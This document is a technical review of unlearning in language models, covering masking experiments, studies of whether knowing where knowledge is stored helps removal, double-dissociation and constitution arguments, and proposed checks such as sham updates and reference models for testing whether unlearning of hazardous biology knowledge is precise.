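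The models' starting knowledge is one such route. A small subnetwork may learn biology less well than a whole model would, and masking also slows other learning. In the original experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the masked model's loss on general subjects matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. Wybitul and colleagues allow for these differences by measuring each model's losses from its own starting point, but equal rises in loss may not remove equal shares of the knowledge. Suppose the biology loss starts at 3.0 in an ordinary model and 3.2 in a masked one, and would be 3.8 in a model that had never read about biology. A rise of 0.4 would then remove half of the ordinary model's advantage and two thirds of the masked model's, so the comparison would understate the benefit of masking. But poorly learned biology might also be easier to remove, so that a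 smaller update would be enough and would do less damage regardless of how entangled the knowledge was.

As a control for part of this problem, Wybitul and colleagues measured how far the retained and adjacent subjects separated from each other. Masking had treated these groups alike, so their separation should have stayed about the same. It grew, but on a logarithmic scale it grew three to four times less than the separation between biology and the retained subjects. If the latter had grown eightfold, the control would have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Wybitul and colleagues suspect absorption, because articles on medicine and chemistry contain biology that nobody labelled.

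The control makes it unlikely that masking pushed all subjects apart by the same amount. It can't rule out other changes specific to biology, such as weaker knowledge of it. It also measures only the representations, not how much the models lost during unlearning. A more direct check would be to unlearn a subject that masking had not singled out, such as history, from all six models. If the heavily masked models also lost less when unlearning history, their advantage would probably not come from the separation of biology.

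Masking separates biology's representations, but its most important side effect may be that it also pushes biology into a small group of weights. If biology texts then produce their strongest gradients in those weights, as Spanish texts did in the bilingual model, gradient ascent on biology will leave the rest of the network mostly unchanged. Storing two subjects in separate weights counts as disentanglement on a broad definition, so the experiment still supports the general claim, but the three measures cover only representations. Like total cholesterol, entanglement may be an ambiguous variable, combining shared representations and shared weights, which have different effects.

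Despite these doubts, the experiment is still an advance over the earlier studies. All six models were trained on the same articles and put through the same unlearning procedures, so neither the data nor the algorithm can explain the differences between them. The models are tiny by current standards, but researchers could probably repeat the experiment on larger ones. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used gradient routing on models with up to 32 billion parameters, though it trained small add-on modules for existing models, which takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) builds separate modules for particular kinds of knowledge into the model from the start.

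### Whether it helps to know where knowledge is stored

If separate storage by itself makes removal cleaner, it could explain much of what Wybitul and colleagues found. Several groups have tested the related idea that unlearning works better when it changes the weights that hold the target knowledge.

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) began with existing methods for finding those weights. They used questions and answers about invented authors and ran NPO on the 10% of feed-forward vectors that each method ranked highest. They scored the trade-off between forgetting and retention from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, three localization methods scored between 0.491 and 0.525, while vectors chosen at random scored 0.529.

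The localization methods might have picked the wrong vectors, so Lee and colleagues stored knowledge in a known set of vectors. They trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while allowing only a random 10% of the vectors to change. Finally, they unlearned the forget set by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%.

| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Vectors holding the planted facts | Other vectors |
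|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.593 | 0.586 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 |
| DPO (trains the model to prefer "I don't know" answers) | 0.492 | 0.497 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 |

Knowing the right place made almost no difference, with a smallest p-value of 0.31 across two models, four methods and two measures. The other vectors could also compensate when Lee and colleagues trained each layer to reproduce the outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. They conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on changing one particular set of weights.

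Results from the *LACUNA* testbed seem to point the other way. Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details of invented people in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups, three to forget and three to retain, and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. With 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorize enough. They measured precision as the chance that a weight holding forget-set details shows more sign of targeted change than one that doesn't. A method that ignored location would score 0.5. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model. An "oracle" that could change only the correct weights scored 0.915.

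These are the percentages of the tokens in the correct answers that the smaller model still reproduced after unlearning:

| | AlphaEdit | MemFlex | SimNPO | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses to forget | 63.2 | 36.8 | 17.7 | 1.6 |
| Details to retain | 58.8 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Phone numbers to forget | 39.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Details to retain | 68.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
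| Birth cities to forget | 56.6 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 |
| Details to retain | 85.1 | 100.0 | 72.7 | 100.0 |

The oracle clearly did best on email addresses. On phone numbers, SimNPO and MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose where to make changes, removed slightly more than the oracle and kept almost everything else. On birth cities, MemFlex matched the oracle. The retention test was also fairly easy, because the details to retain were always a different kind from those to forget.

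The oracle differed from the other methods in its loss as well as its location. It used gradient difference, while SimNPO, for example, has its own loss. A fair comparison would be to run gradient difference on a random set of weights of the same size, as Lee and colleagues did with their four methods. Without that, we can't tell how much of the oracle's advantage came from knowing the location.

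Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, give another reason to separate the two questions. They planted facts in either a model's main weights or a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and built a score that identified the storage location almost perfectly. They then ran NPO on each location in turn. Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of 36 facts, so the storage location was the better one to change for only 17, no better than chance. The best location also depended on the loss. In another experiment, they selected weights for NPO and for SimNPO, and only about 14% of the weights in either selection were in both.

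### Why the localization tests disagree

Location seems to matter more for whether knowledge stays removed than for how much damage the removal does. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues trained the models further on other people's details and counted how many forgotten profiles came back. The oracle leaked the fewest for email addresses, but SimNPO did equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers. Lee and colleagues measured forgetting and retention but did not retrain their models in this way.

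Both sets of results could be right. Suppose a stored vector adds "born in Paris" to a model's activations. An update can erase that vector, or it can change another vector to cancel the first. The model's answers might be the same either way, but further training could more easily undo the cancellation, because the original vector is still there.

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with facts that models had learned in ordinary training, such as which sport an athlete plays. They compared two ways of locating a fact. Output tracing, which includes the method Meng and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, picks out the parts of the model with the greatest effect on the answer. The alternative picks out the layers where the model retrieves the fact. For the athletes, these were the layers where a simple classifier became much better at reading the sport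 from the activations. They fine-tuned only the selected parts to make the model give a new answer, with the same number of trainable weights for both methods.

Edits to the lookup layers carried over from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions much better than edits by output tracing did. When Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the correct sports for half of the athletes, models edited by output tracing recovered up to 63% of the other half, while models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%. After edits by output tracing, a classifier could still read almost every original sport from the early layers. Guo and colleagues argue that output tracing tends to select the parts that turn a fact into an answer, so an edit there leaves the fact available by other routes.

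The location of the edit made less difference to collateral damage. On CounterFact, the other approaches disturbed neighbouring facts only slightly more than edits to the lookup layers did. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete in a whole sport, most approaches also did about equally well on the original tests, so editing the lookup layers had little advantage there. Their evidence for localization therefore mainly concerns durability, which Wybitul and colleagues did not test.

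Lee and colleagues' result makes it somewhat less likely that location alone explains the fourfold difference under WGA. It doesn't rule this out, because their planted vectors had already been trained on the retain set and throughout the model's earlier training, so changing the right vectors could still damage other knowledge. In the masked Wikipedia models, the biology subnetwork was probably used for little else, since part of the training had trained the rest of the model to work without it.

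The models from *LACUNA* could help distinguish the two explanations. Masks used in training keep the details to forget and the details to retain in different weights, but both kinds come from similar profiles of invented people, so the models may well represent them in similar ways. Researchers could run the same unlearning method on these models and on versions trained without masks. If the masked versions lost less of the information they were meant to retain, separate storage would be enough to reduce collateral damage even where representations overlap.

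## What joint losses show about how capabilities are organized

In the masking experiment, researchers changed how separately a model represented biology and then measured the damage from unlearning. Losses alone are much weaker evidence of how a model's abilities are organized, because at least four kinds of organization can lead one update to lower the same two scores. People who read benchmark results usually conclude from such a pair of losses that the model uses the same ability for both tests.

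When an update meant to remove ability A also lowers the score for ability B, there are several possible explanations. The tests for A and B may draw on the same ability. A and B may be separate abilities that share some weights, and the update may have been too imprecise to change one without the other. B may depend on A, as bookkeeping depends on arithmetic. Or A may be part of B, as knowing French verbs is part of knowing French.

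| Organization | Damage aimed at A | Damage aimed at B | What a more precise update could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Lowers both | Lowers both | Neither score can fall alone |
| Separate abilities, shared weights | Often lowers both | Often lowers both | Lower either one alone |
| B depends on A | Lowers both, unless B has a substitute for A | Can spare A | Lower B alone, but not A alone |
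| A is part of B | Lowers both, unless another part of B improves | Can spare A | Lower the rest of B and spare A |

Dependence and parthood lead to almost the same losses, so scores alone will rarely show which relation holds between two capabilities. Stating the lost facts in the prompt may help to tell them apart. This is like giving a calculator to a bookkeeper who can no longer add, who can then do the accounts again without having relearned arithmetic. If the model can again answer questions that are not themselves about A, those answers probably depended on A.

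### Losses in both directions

Neuropsychologists have long faced this problem, because strokes and surgery seldom damage one function at a time. Their standard evidence is the double dissociation, in which one patient has lost X and kept Y while another has lost Y and kept X. In a famous example, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he could repeat a short list of digits about as well as most people. Another patient, K.F., could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet his long-term learning was normal.

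Results from either patient alone would prove little, since one task might be harder than the other. Together, they rule out a single ability behind both tasks, assuming that more of that ability never lowers either score. Molaison repeated digits better than K.F., so he would have had more of the ability. He should then have done at least as well as K.F. at long-term learning, but he did far worse.

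A double dissociation does not show that a brain or a model stores the two abilities in different places. Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and two abilities, X = w₁ + w₂ = 4 and Y = w₁ − w₂ = 2. Lowering both weights by 1 reduces X to 2 and leaves Y at 2. Lowering w₁ by 1 and raising w₂ by 1 reduces Y to 0 and leaves X at 4. The abilities doubly dissociate, although each uses both weights. Deleting w₁ lowers both abilities by 3, so whether they dissociate depends on the kind of damage.

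The psychologist David Plaut studied a larger case in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). His network read words by way of their meaning and had no separate components for concrete and abstract words, but damage to some connections mainly hurt abstract words, and damage to others mainly hurt concrete ones. Equal amounts of random damage also had different effects from one run to the next. An unlearning researcher may try dozens of settings and random seeds, and picking the two runs that look most opposite could produce a double dissociation by chance. The pattern therefore needs to appear again in new runs.

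Failing to find a dissociation is also weak evidence that two capabilities share a mechanism. A stroke can destroy two unrelated functions because one artery supplies the brain areas responsible for both. Similarly, an edit that shatters a model's representations can damage facts that have little to do with each other.

A double dissociation shows that each ability depends on something the other does not, though the two may still share a great deal. The Zephyr result is at best half of a double dissociation, because the hazard score fell and the MMLU score barely moved. The other half would be a model that lost its general knowledge but kept its hazard score. That may be impossible when the hazard test is written in technical English, in which case hazardous knowledge, at least as the test measures it, depends on general ability.

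### Removing mathematics and removing code

Mathematics and programming are a useful test case because researchers can try to remove either one. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tried to remove each from four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using GSM8K for mathematics and a set of short Python exercises for programming.

An existing method, Selective Pruning, deletes the feed-forward neurons that matter much more for examples of one skill than for examples of another. It removed mathematical ability and left programming largely intact. When the researchers used it to remove programming instead, the models produced nonsense, even when they deleted only 0.01% of neurons.

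This one-way dissociation could mean that mathematics depends on programming, or that the deleted neurons did something every answer needs. A model that writes nonsense would fail a written history test too. Li, Sun and Weng found two neurons in a Gemma model that responded most strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets but also responded to numbers. They suspect that the two skills share neurons, which is plausible. To show that mathematics in particular depends on programming, they would need to remove programming while leaving unrelated abilities working.

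The paper's best method, Key Space Detection, seems to supply the missing direction. For most of the skills tested, it cut the target score by more than 80% and other scores, including MMLU, by less than 10%. It records activations in a feed-forward layer for examples of the unwanted skill and draws a box around them that extends α standard deviations either side of the average in each dimension. If a new question's activations fall inside the box, the system stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, a box with α between about 15 and 20 contained all the mathematics questions and none of the programming ones.

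The model can still do mathematics, and the system only stops it from answering. The separate clusters show that the model represents the two sets of questions differently, which may partly be because the questions are laid out differently, but not that it solves them with different mechanisms. The researchers also ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a typical run may separate the skills less cleanly.

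Another of their methods, Neuron Adjust, does interfere with the processing by shifting neurons toward the values they take when the model uses the skill to be kept. They tried it on reading comprehension in seven languages. Removing English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also badly hurt at least one other language. Li, Sun and Weng suggest that these languages may share a set of neuron values. Because the method adjusts each neuron separately, it could also have disturbed combinations of neurons that many languages need.

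### One fact in several languages

Experiments across languages are more informative, because the same fact can be tested in both English and Spanish. In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) translated TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters.

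For each language, researchers looked for the directions in weight space used for the facts but not for unrelated control tasks. They then split these directions into a subspace shared by all the languages and a residual for each language, perpendicular to the shared subspace. Removing the shared subspace made the model forget the facts in every language, but it kept most of its general ability. Removing one language's residual made the model forget the facts in that language and modestly reduced its ability there, but had little effect on the other languages.

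If both results are right, a correct answer in English or Spanish needs both the shared part and that language's residual. Removing one language's residual impairs that language but spares the other, so the two languages doubly dissociate even though they rely on the same shared subspace. A researcher who had removed only the residuals could easily have concluded that the model stored every fact separately in each language.

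The residuals may help the model put facts into words in one language rather than hold any facts themselves. Removing them would then look like forgetting. Lizzo and Heck present these removals only in a chart and report no control in which they removed a random subspace of the same size.

Lizzo and Heck measure forgetting with a p-value and count anything above 0.1 as success. In the original TOFU benchmark, a high value means that a statistical test found no significant difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the facts. Lizzo and Heck say the comparison is with the original model, but their untouched models score almost zero, which fits TOFU's definition. The test can miss real differences, so a pass doesn't show how much the model forgot.

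The script used for Hindi made a surprising difference. After Llama 3 unlearned the facts in English, the value was 0.174 for Hindi in Latin letters but 0.040 for Hindi in its usual script. In the other direction, unlearning in romanized Hindi gave 0.112 for English, while unlearning in the usual script gave 0.002. Both versions contained the same facts in the same language, so the overlap between two bodies of knowledge in a model can depend on the script they are written in.

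### When one ability is part of another

A whole and its parts raise a different problem, because no method, however precise, can change the whole without changing at least one part. For example, the MMLU average cannot change unless the score in at least one subject changes. Subject scores can change while the average stays the same, since the changes can cancel out.

Philosophers of science use "constitution" for the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and the workings of its parts. Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that researchers can detect constitution by intervening in both directions. If changing a part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part, then the part belongs to the mechanism.

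Baumgartner and Gebharter object in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that a surgical intervention on a whole is impossible. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Cells at the base of the leaf release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse, and these events make up the folding. Touching the plant changes the folding and the cells together. The folding doesn't cause the potassium release, because the release is part of it, so the touch must reach the cells by a route that bypasses the folding. This violates Woodward's condition M2, and so would any other way of making the leaf fold.

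Baumgartner and Gebharter treat this obstacle as evidence. One fat-handed intervention proves nothing about constitution, since a touch could have two unrelated effects. But suppose researchers keep finding new ways to make the leaf fold, and every one of them also changes the cells. If the folding and the cells were unrelated, someone should eventually find a cause that affects only the folding, and constitution explains why nobody does. The conclusion remains open to revision, because researchers might still find such a cause.

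This argument requires interventions on the whole, but unlearning targets the supposed part. So the fact that unlearning methods keep damaging both hazardous biology and general knowledge doesn't show that the first is part of the second. To test that, one would have to lower general knowledge in many ways and check whether knowledge of hazardous biology always changed. It presumably wouldn't, since a model could forget medieval history and keep its virology. The argument can show only that general knowledge never changes without a change in at least one of a set of subjects.

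Even for interventions on the whole, the argument depends on how thorough the search was. Repeated failures with gradient ascent might reflect a shortcoming of that method. Also, nothing can uncouple a whole from its parts, but the masking experiment suggests that training can weaken the coupling considerably.

### Craver's reply and the 2025 rejoinder

Craver, Glennan and Povich reply in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* that scientists never intervene on a whole in the way their critics suppose. They redescribe a mechanism as a process that runs from an input, such as a tap on the head of the worm *C. elegans*, to an output, such as the worm backing away. An experimenter who seems to intervene on the whole actually sets the input and observes what happens later in the process.

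On this account, three experiments can establish that a neuron belongs to the mechanism. Silencing the neuron while tapping the worm should stop or alter the retreat. Stimulating it without a tap should produce the retreat. An ordinary tap that makes the worm retreat should also activate the neuron. Together, these results show that the neuron lies causally between input and output, which is what Craver and colleagues take constitution to be. They add that the neuron's activity must match in kind and range across the experiments. If a tap makes the neuron fire in irregular bursts, for example, stimulating it to fire at a steady 80 spikes a second tests a different activity.

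The matching condition is useful for language models. A researcher could test whether some activation helps a model answer virology questions by suppressing it, inducing it and observing it during ordinary questions. RMU would be a poor way to suppress it, because ordinary text probably never produces the activations RMU creates. A wrong answer after RMU may therefore be weak evidence about what the original activation normally does.

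Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that this turns constitution into ordinary causation. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* makes the same objection, though it accepts that the new account avoids the original incoherence. Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which all the experiments succeed but the conclusion is false. In their case, a component responds to the input only in one context and affects the output only in others. Each experiment succeeds in a suitable context, but the component never carries anything from input to output. Prompts are contexts for a language model, so a researcher should run all three experiments on the same prompts.

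Their other objection matters more for unlearning. The three experiments can show that a part belongs to a mechanism, but a part that fails them may still belong, because a backup may have hidden its contribution. For example, a person who loses one kidney can still regulate the concentration of their blood. Developers who want to remove hazardous biology need to show that general ability doesn't depend on it. Baumgartner and Casini defend a theory that does define what is outside a mechanism. Under this theory, a part is a constituent only if it belongs to a minimal set of parts that no newly discovered cause of the whole can bypass. Researchers still can't prove that a part is outside, but they can support that conclusion by searching at length for such a set that includes the part and not finding one.

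In principle, one well-chosen experiment could replace the long search. In *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel describe an intervention that simultaneously changes the whole and exactly one candidate part at each lower level. Since the whole can't change unless some part does, those candidates must belong to it. If a researcher changed a model's virology score and no other subject score, and the MMLU average moved, virology would have to be part of the average. To apply this test to a model's underlying abilities, however, unlearning researchers would first have to show that an update had changed only one of them, which they can't yet do.

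### Whether hazardous biology is part of general knowledge

What a joint loss of hazardous biology and general knowledge shows depends on what "general knowledge" means. If it means everything a model knows, it includes hazardous biology, so even a perfect update would lower it a little, and that loss would not be collateral damage. If it means an ability that helps with every subject, such as understanding technical prose, then hazardous biology is distinct from it, and a joint loss tells us something about how the model's capabilities are organized.

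A fall in a model's average MMLU score can include both unwanted damage and intended removal. Zephyr's virology loss after CUT accounts for about a third of the fall in its average, if all subjects count equally. The WMDP researchers regarded that loss as excessive, but someone who wanted a model with no virology knowledge would call it a success. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by saying in advance which subjects they are targeting.

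"Hazardous biology" may be no more unified than "general knowledge". Eronen distinguishes a single property that can arise in several ways, as a room can be warm because of sunlight or a radiator, from a single name that covers several properties with different causes and effects. In the second case, the concept splits under closer study. If the history of bioweapons programmes and the protocols for reconstructing viruses doubly dissociate, hazardous biology has split in this way. The joint loss that needed explaining might then involve only protocols and cell biology, not the history.

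A researcher could look for such a split in the answers. Eronen explains that a standard measurement model with one hidden attribute assumes that, among people with the same level of the attribute, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. The researcher could make many partly unlearned copies of a model and compare those with the same total score on WMDP biology. If copies that miss one protocol question tend to miss the others but still get the history questions right, a single attribute doesn't explain the scores.

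### Correlations between different models

Factor analyses of benchmark scores also address how capabilities are organized, without damaging any model. One from 2026 found a single dominant factor across 156 models. But these analyses describe how scores vary between models, which may have little to do with how any one model works.

The correlation between two test scores across models doesn't show whether each model uses the same weights for both subjects. Suppose that a small, a medium and a large model score 40, 60 and 80 on a law test, and the same on a chemistry test. The scores are perfectly correlated, and a single factor explains all the variation in them. Yet each model might store law and chemistry in separate weights, so that removing its knowledge of chemistry would leave its knowledge of law intact. Conversely, if developers with equal budgets had to choose between more law text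 and more chemistry text, the scores would be negatively correlated even if every model used the same weights for both.

Factor scores can still be useful for prediction. Eronen distinguishes hard measurement, in which the attribute causes the reading, from soft measurement, such as a questionnaire score that predicts whether people will change jobs even though nobody knows exactly what produces the score. A general factor for language models looks like soft measurement. It may predict how a new, unaltered model will do on a benchmark it hasn't been tested on, but a developer can't use it to predict what else a model will lose if they remove its knowledge of virology.

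It would be better to apply the same statistics to many damaged copies of one model. Size and training history would no longer vary, so scores that fell together would be evidence about how that model's capabilities are organized. The copies would need to be made using several methods and many targets, so that the pattern didn't just reflect one kind of damage.

### How much of the organization comes from training

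A researcher who does all this and establishes that biology and chemistry are entangled in a model has not shown that they are inseparable as subjects. The models in the masking experiment all learned biology from the same articles, yet removing it did much more damage in some models than in others.

Results for translated facts about invented authors support the same conclusion. When Lizzo and Heck removed the English versions from Llama 3, the Spanish versions passed their test for forgetting, with a value of 0.197. In Mistral, which they describe as an English-only model, the same method gave about 4 × 10⁻⁸, so the Spanish versions seem to have survived. The models differ in other ways too, but both had to learn the same facts. Kale and Harris similarly found that some ordinary concepts were easy to separate in one model and hard in another.

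The subject matter must still set some limits. Nobody can work out why a virus fails to replicate without knowing something about cells. A model might memorize the answers to a list of questions about viruses and keep them in weights it uses for nothing else, but it would struggle with a new question. Virology should therefore depend partly on cell biology in any model that reasons well about viruses. The best evidence for this dependence would be a joint loss that appeared in models from different developers, with different training data, including models trained specifically to keep the two subjects separate.

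## How to test whether an intervention was precise

Researchers who use unlearning to study how a model's abilities are organized, or what a test measures, need to know how precise their updates were. Most papers on unlearning offer as evidence a low score on the target and a steady score on a general test. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) removes one step of a model's written reasoning to find out whether the final answer depended on it. It goes a little further than most, checking that the step became less probable, that the model's answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and that its MMLU score held up. An update could pass these checks and still have changed the answer for some reason other than the loss of the step.

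Conditions M1 to M4 suggest a fuller set of checks, each aimed at a different rival explanation of a lower score:

| Check | Rival explanation it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the target knowledge in several formats | The model lost a wording or format and kept the knowledge | Established, but many papers skip it |
| Test other abilities at graded distances from the target | The damage is concentrated near the target, where an average hides it | Established, mostly since 2025 |
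| Run a sham with the same method and size of weight change but an irrelevant forget set | Any update of that kind and size would have lowered the score | Proposal |
| Compare methods at equal forgetting, over a range of strengths | One method looks cleaner because it removed less | Established, but not routine |
| Use several methods with different side effects | A side effect of one method lowered the score | Established for ranking methods, a proposal for validating tests |
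| Compare with a model never trained on the material | The other losses follow from lacking the knowledge, however it was removed | Established for planted knowledge |

### Asking for the same fact in different ways

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* introduces a benchmark called SUITE, which asks about each fact in three ways. A direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, without naming the shuttle. Each question has 15 wordings, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them brings it out. These are the percentages of 25 Challenger facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama still knew after unlearning with an older dataset:

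| | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 |

Judged by direct questions alone, RMU appears to remove the facts almost perfectly. The indirect questions show that most of the facts were still in the model. The reverse questions are weaker evidence, because a model can answer "Challenger" if it retains the fact that the shuttle broke apart but has lost the date.

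### Measuring damage at graded distances

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, extracted 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions and found the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in meaning to each. A language model then wrote five questions per article, which gave 352,961 different questions. For each distance x from the target, they computed

ripple(x) = average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

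Eight unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, all released by other researchers, lost the most accuracy close to the target when tested this way. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance from the target. Gradient difference reduced accuracy at every distance, although earlier work using MMLU had reported little general damage to the same models.

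Rinberg and colleagues found that the ELM and RMU curves each looked nearly the same on the other models they tried, so they conclude that the pattern of damage comes from the method. Kale and Harris found that the model mattered a great deal. Both findings could be right, because different models can lose different topics while the average over 584 topics stays the same.

The distances between topics and the target are only approximate. When human workers compared two topics, they agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time if one was very close to the target and the other far away, but only at chance level if both were far away. The answer key is also unbalanced. The correct option is C for 44% of the questions and D for only 8%, so a broken model would score much higher by always picking C than by always picking D. Rinberg and colleagues say this cannot affect before-and-after comparisons,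 but it can if unlearning changes which letter the model picks by default. Shuffling the options would fix this.

SUITE adds questions that resemble the target only in form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres when the target is about space shuttles. Gradient difference lowered the Llama model's score on these questions from 36% to 6%. Sorting questions by meaning alone would have missed that loss.

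### A sham intervention

A sham update is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial. The researcher runs the same unlearning method with a forget set unrelated to the hazard test, such as papers on ceramics, and stops when the weights have changed as much as they did in the real run. If the hazard score falls almost as far as it did in the real run, the original drop is only weak evidence that the method removed hazardous knowledge.

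*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) tests whether restoring particular features repairs an unlearned model and, as a control, adds the same number of random features. This separates the effect of the chosen features from the effect of adding any features.

The closest evidence on irrelevant forget sets comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*. They taught a model ten facts about each of 20 invented authors and then ran gradient ascent for 60 steps, either on five of the known facts per author or on those five plus five facts that the model had never seen. These are the average probabilities that the model gave to correct answers:

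| | Facts to forget | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Known facts only | 0.312 | 0.658 |
| Known and never-seen facts | 0.292 | 0.412 |

The never-seen facts hardly improved the forgetting but did considerable damage elsewhere. Much of that damage was lost confidence rather than wrong answers, since the model's answers about other authors matched the correct wording almost as well in both runs (0.640 and 0.609 on a scale from 0 to 1).

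A sham update should try to remove irrelevant material that the model knows. Trying to remove unfamiliar material may do more damage than the real update, and a genuine effect would then be wrongly attributed to general damage. The model should predict the sham texts about as well as the hazardous texts, and the two sets should have a similar length and density of technical terms. Both updates should also change weights in the same layers, which is easy to arrange for RMU because it edits only three.

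### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

A gentle update nearly always looks more precise than a harsh one. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, make updates comparable by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) · original + α · unlearned

Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the model fairly smoothly from untouched to fully unlearned, without more training. Wang and colleagues use the largest α that preserves most of the knowledge the model should keep, then compare how much of the target knowledge is gone. They measure recall by how little of an answer's beginning the model needs to complete it, with a higher score meaning better recall.

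On one task with Llama 2 7B, the original model scored 0.77 on the target. Gradient ascent at full strength brought scores on both the target and the retained knowledge close to zero. After mixing, the gradient ascent model scored 0.70 on the target, compared with 0.11 for NPO. Most of the apparent removal under gradient ascent was therefore general damage to the model. The match was imperfect because the gradient ascent model kept somewhat more of the retained knowledge than the NPO model, but that difference is small compared with the gap in removal.

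To validate a test, it makes more sense to choose α so that the methods remove equal amounts of the target, and then compare their other effects. Equal training is a poor substitute because it doesn't guarantee equal removal, and side effects can grow as more of the target is removed. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026), which tries to remove mathematical reasoning that a model gained from reinforcement learning, compares three losses at "matched strength", meaning the same learning rate and number of steps. In its results, doubling the learning rate cut the number of target problems solved from 37 to 28 out of 150, and also cut the number solved on a separate arithmetic test from 190 to 182 out of 256.

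Using several methods helps only if their side effects differ. A result that holds under both RMU and NPO is unlikely to come from distorted activations alone. But two methods that use the same virology papers as the forget set could both damage the model's handling of ordinary scientific English. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that how researchers construct the target can change both removal and collateral damage, even with the same method. Researchers should therefore vary the forget set as well as the method.

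### A model that never saw the material

In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small models two sets of invented facts, one to forget and one to keep. They also trained reference models on the same texts with the facts to forget left out, much as Kale and Harris did with their harmless examples.

Retraining is noisy. When Yang and Yeung retrained the references, the loss on individual facts shifted by no more than 0.93 nats in nine cases out of ten, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. An unlearned model that comes this close to a reference is about as close to it as another reference would be.

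The result of this comparison also depends on how the facts are worded. Many unlearned models matched the reference model, which had never learned the facts, on the phrasings used in training. On new paraphrases, however, their average loss was 2.82 nats lower than the reference model's, which means they gave the supposedly forgotten facts about 17 times the probability that it did.

Yang and Yeung also tested the reference models against the thresholds they had set for damage and recovery, and only 1 in 45 passed them all. The thresholds were too strict even for models with nothing to forget. Any laboratory that sets a threshold for precise unlearning should first check whether reference models pass it.

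For knowledge from ordinary training, making a reference requires retraining the whole model without the hazardous papers. A check that takes less compute is to compare the unlearned model's loss on the target facts with its loss on similar facts that it never learned. If the loss is still lower on the target facts, some knowledge remains. In a separate test with known answers, this check flagged all 45 models that had not been unlearned and wrongly rejected one of 45 references. The check needs enough comparison facts. With four facts of each kind, there are only 70 ways to rank them, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, which is too large to meet the threshold of 1/400 that Yang and Yeung needed when testing 20 models at once. With four target facts and 16 comparison facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4,845.

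### Testing a hazard test from start to finish

Suppose researchers want to show that the biology part of WMDP measures hazardous knowledge and not general ability. They first list which topics count as hazardous and which neighbouring topics the model should still know, so that they can't reclassify lost knowledge afterwards. They also fix the settings and the number of random seeds.

Testers then need evidence from outside WMDP about whether the model still has the hazardous knowledge, so they write open-ended, reverse and indirect questions on the hazardous topics. They also prepare a version of WMDP with the necessary facts in the prompt. A model that has only lost the facts should do well on this version, whereas one that can no longer read technical questions should still fail. Rinberg and colleagues checked their own questions by giving them to human workers with and without the facts.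 The workers got 71–76% right with the facts and 46–48% without them.

The experiment has four kinds of run:

- Removal runs apply RMU, NPO and gradient difference to the hazardous topics at several strengths, with two differently written forget sets.
- Sham runs apply the same methods to ceramics papers, with weight changes of the same size.
- General-damage runs try to weaken general ability while training on the hazardous papers to keep that knowledge in place.
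- Planted runs teach the model about an invented virus, remove that knowledge, and compare the result with copies that never learned it.

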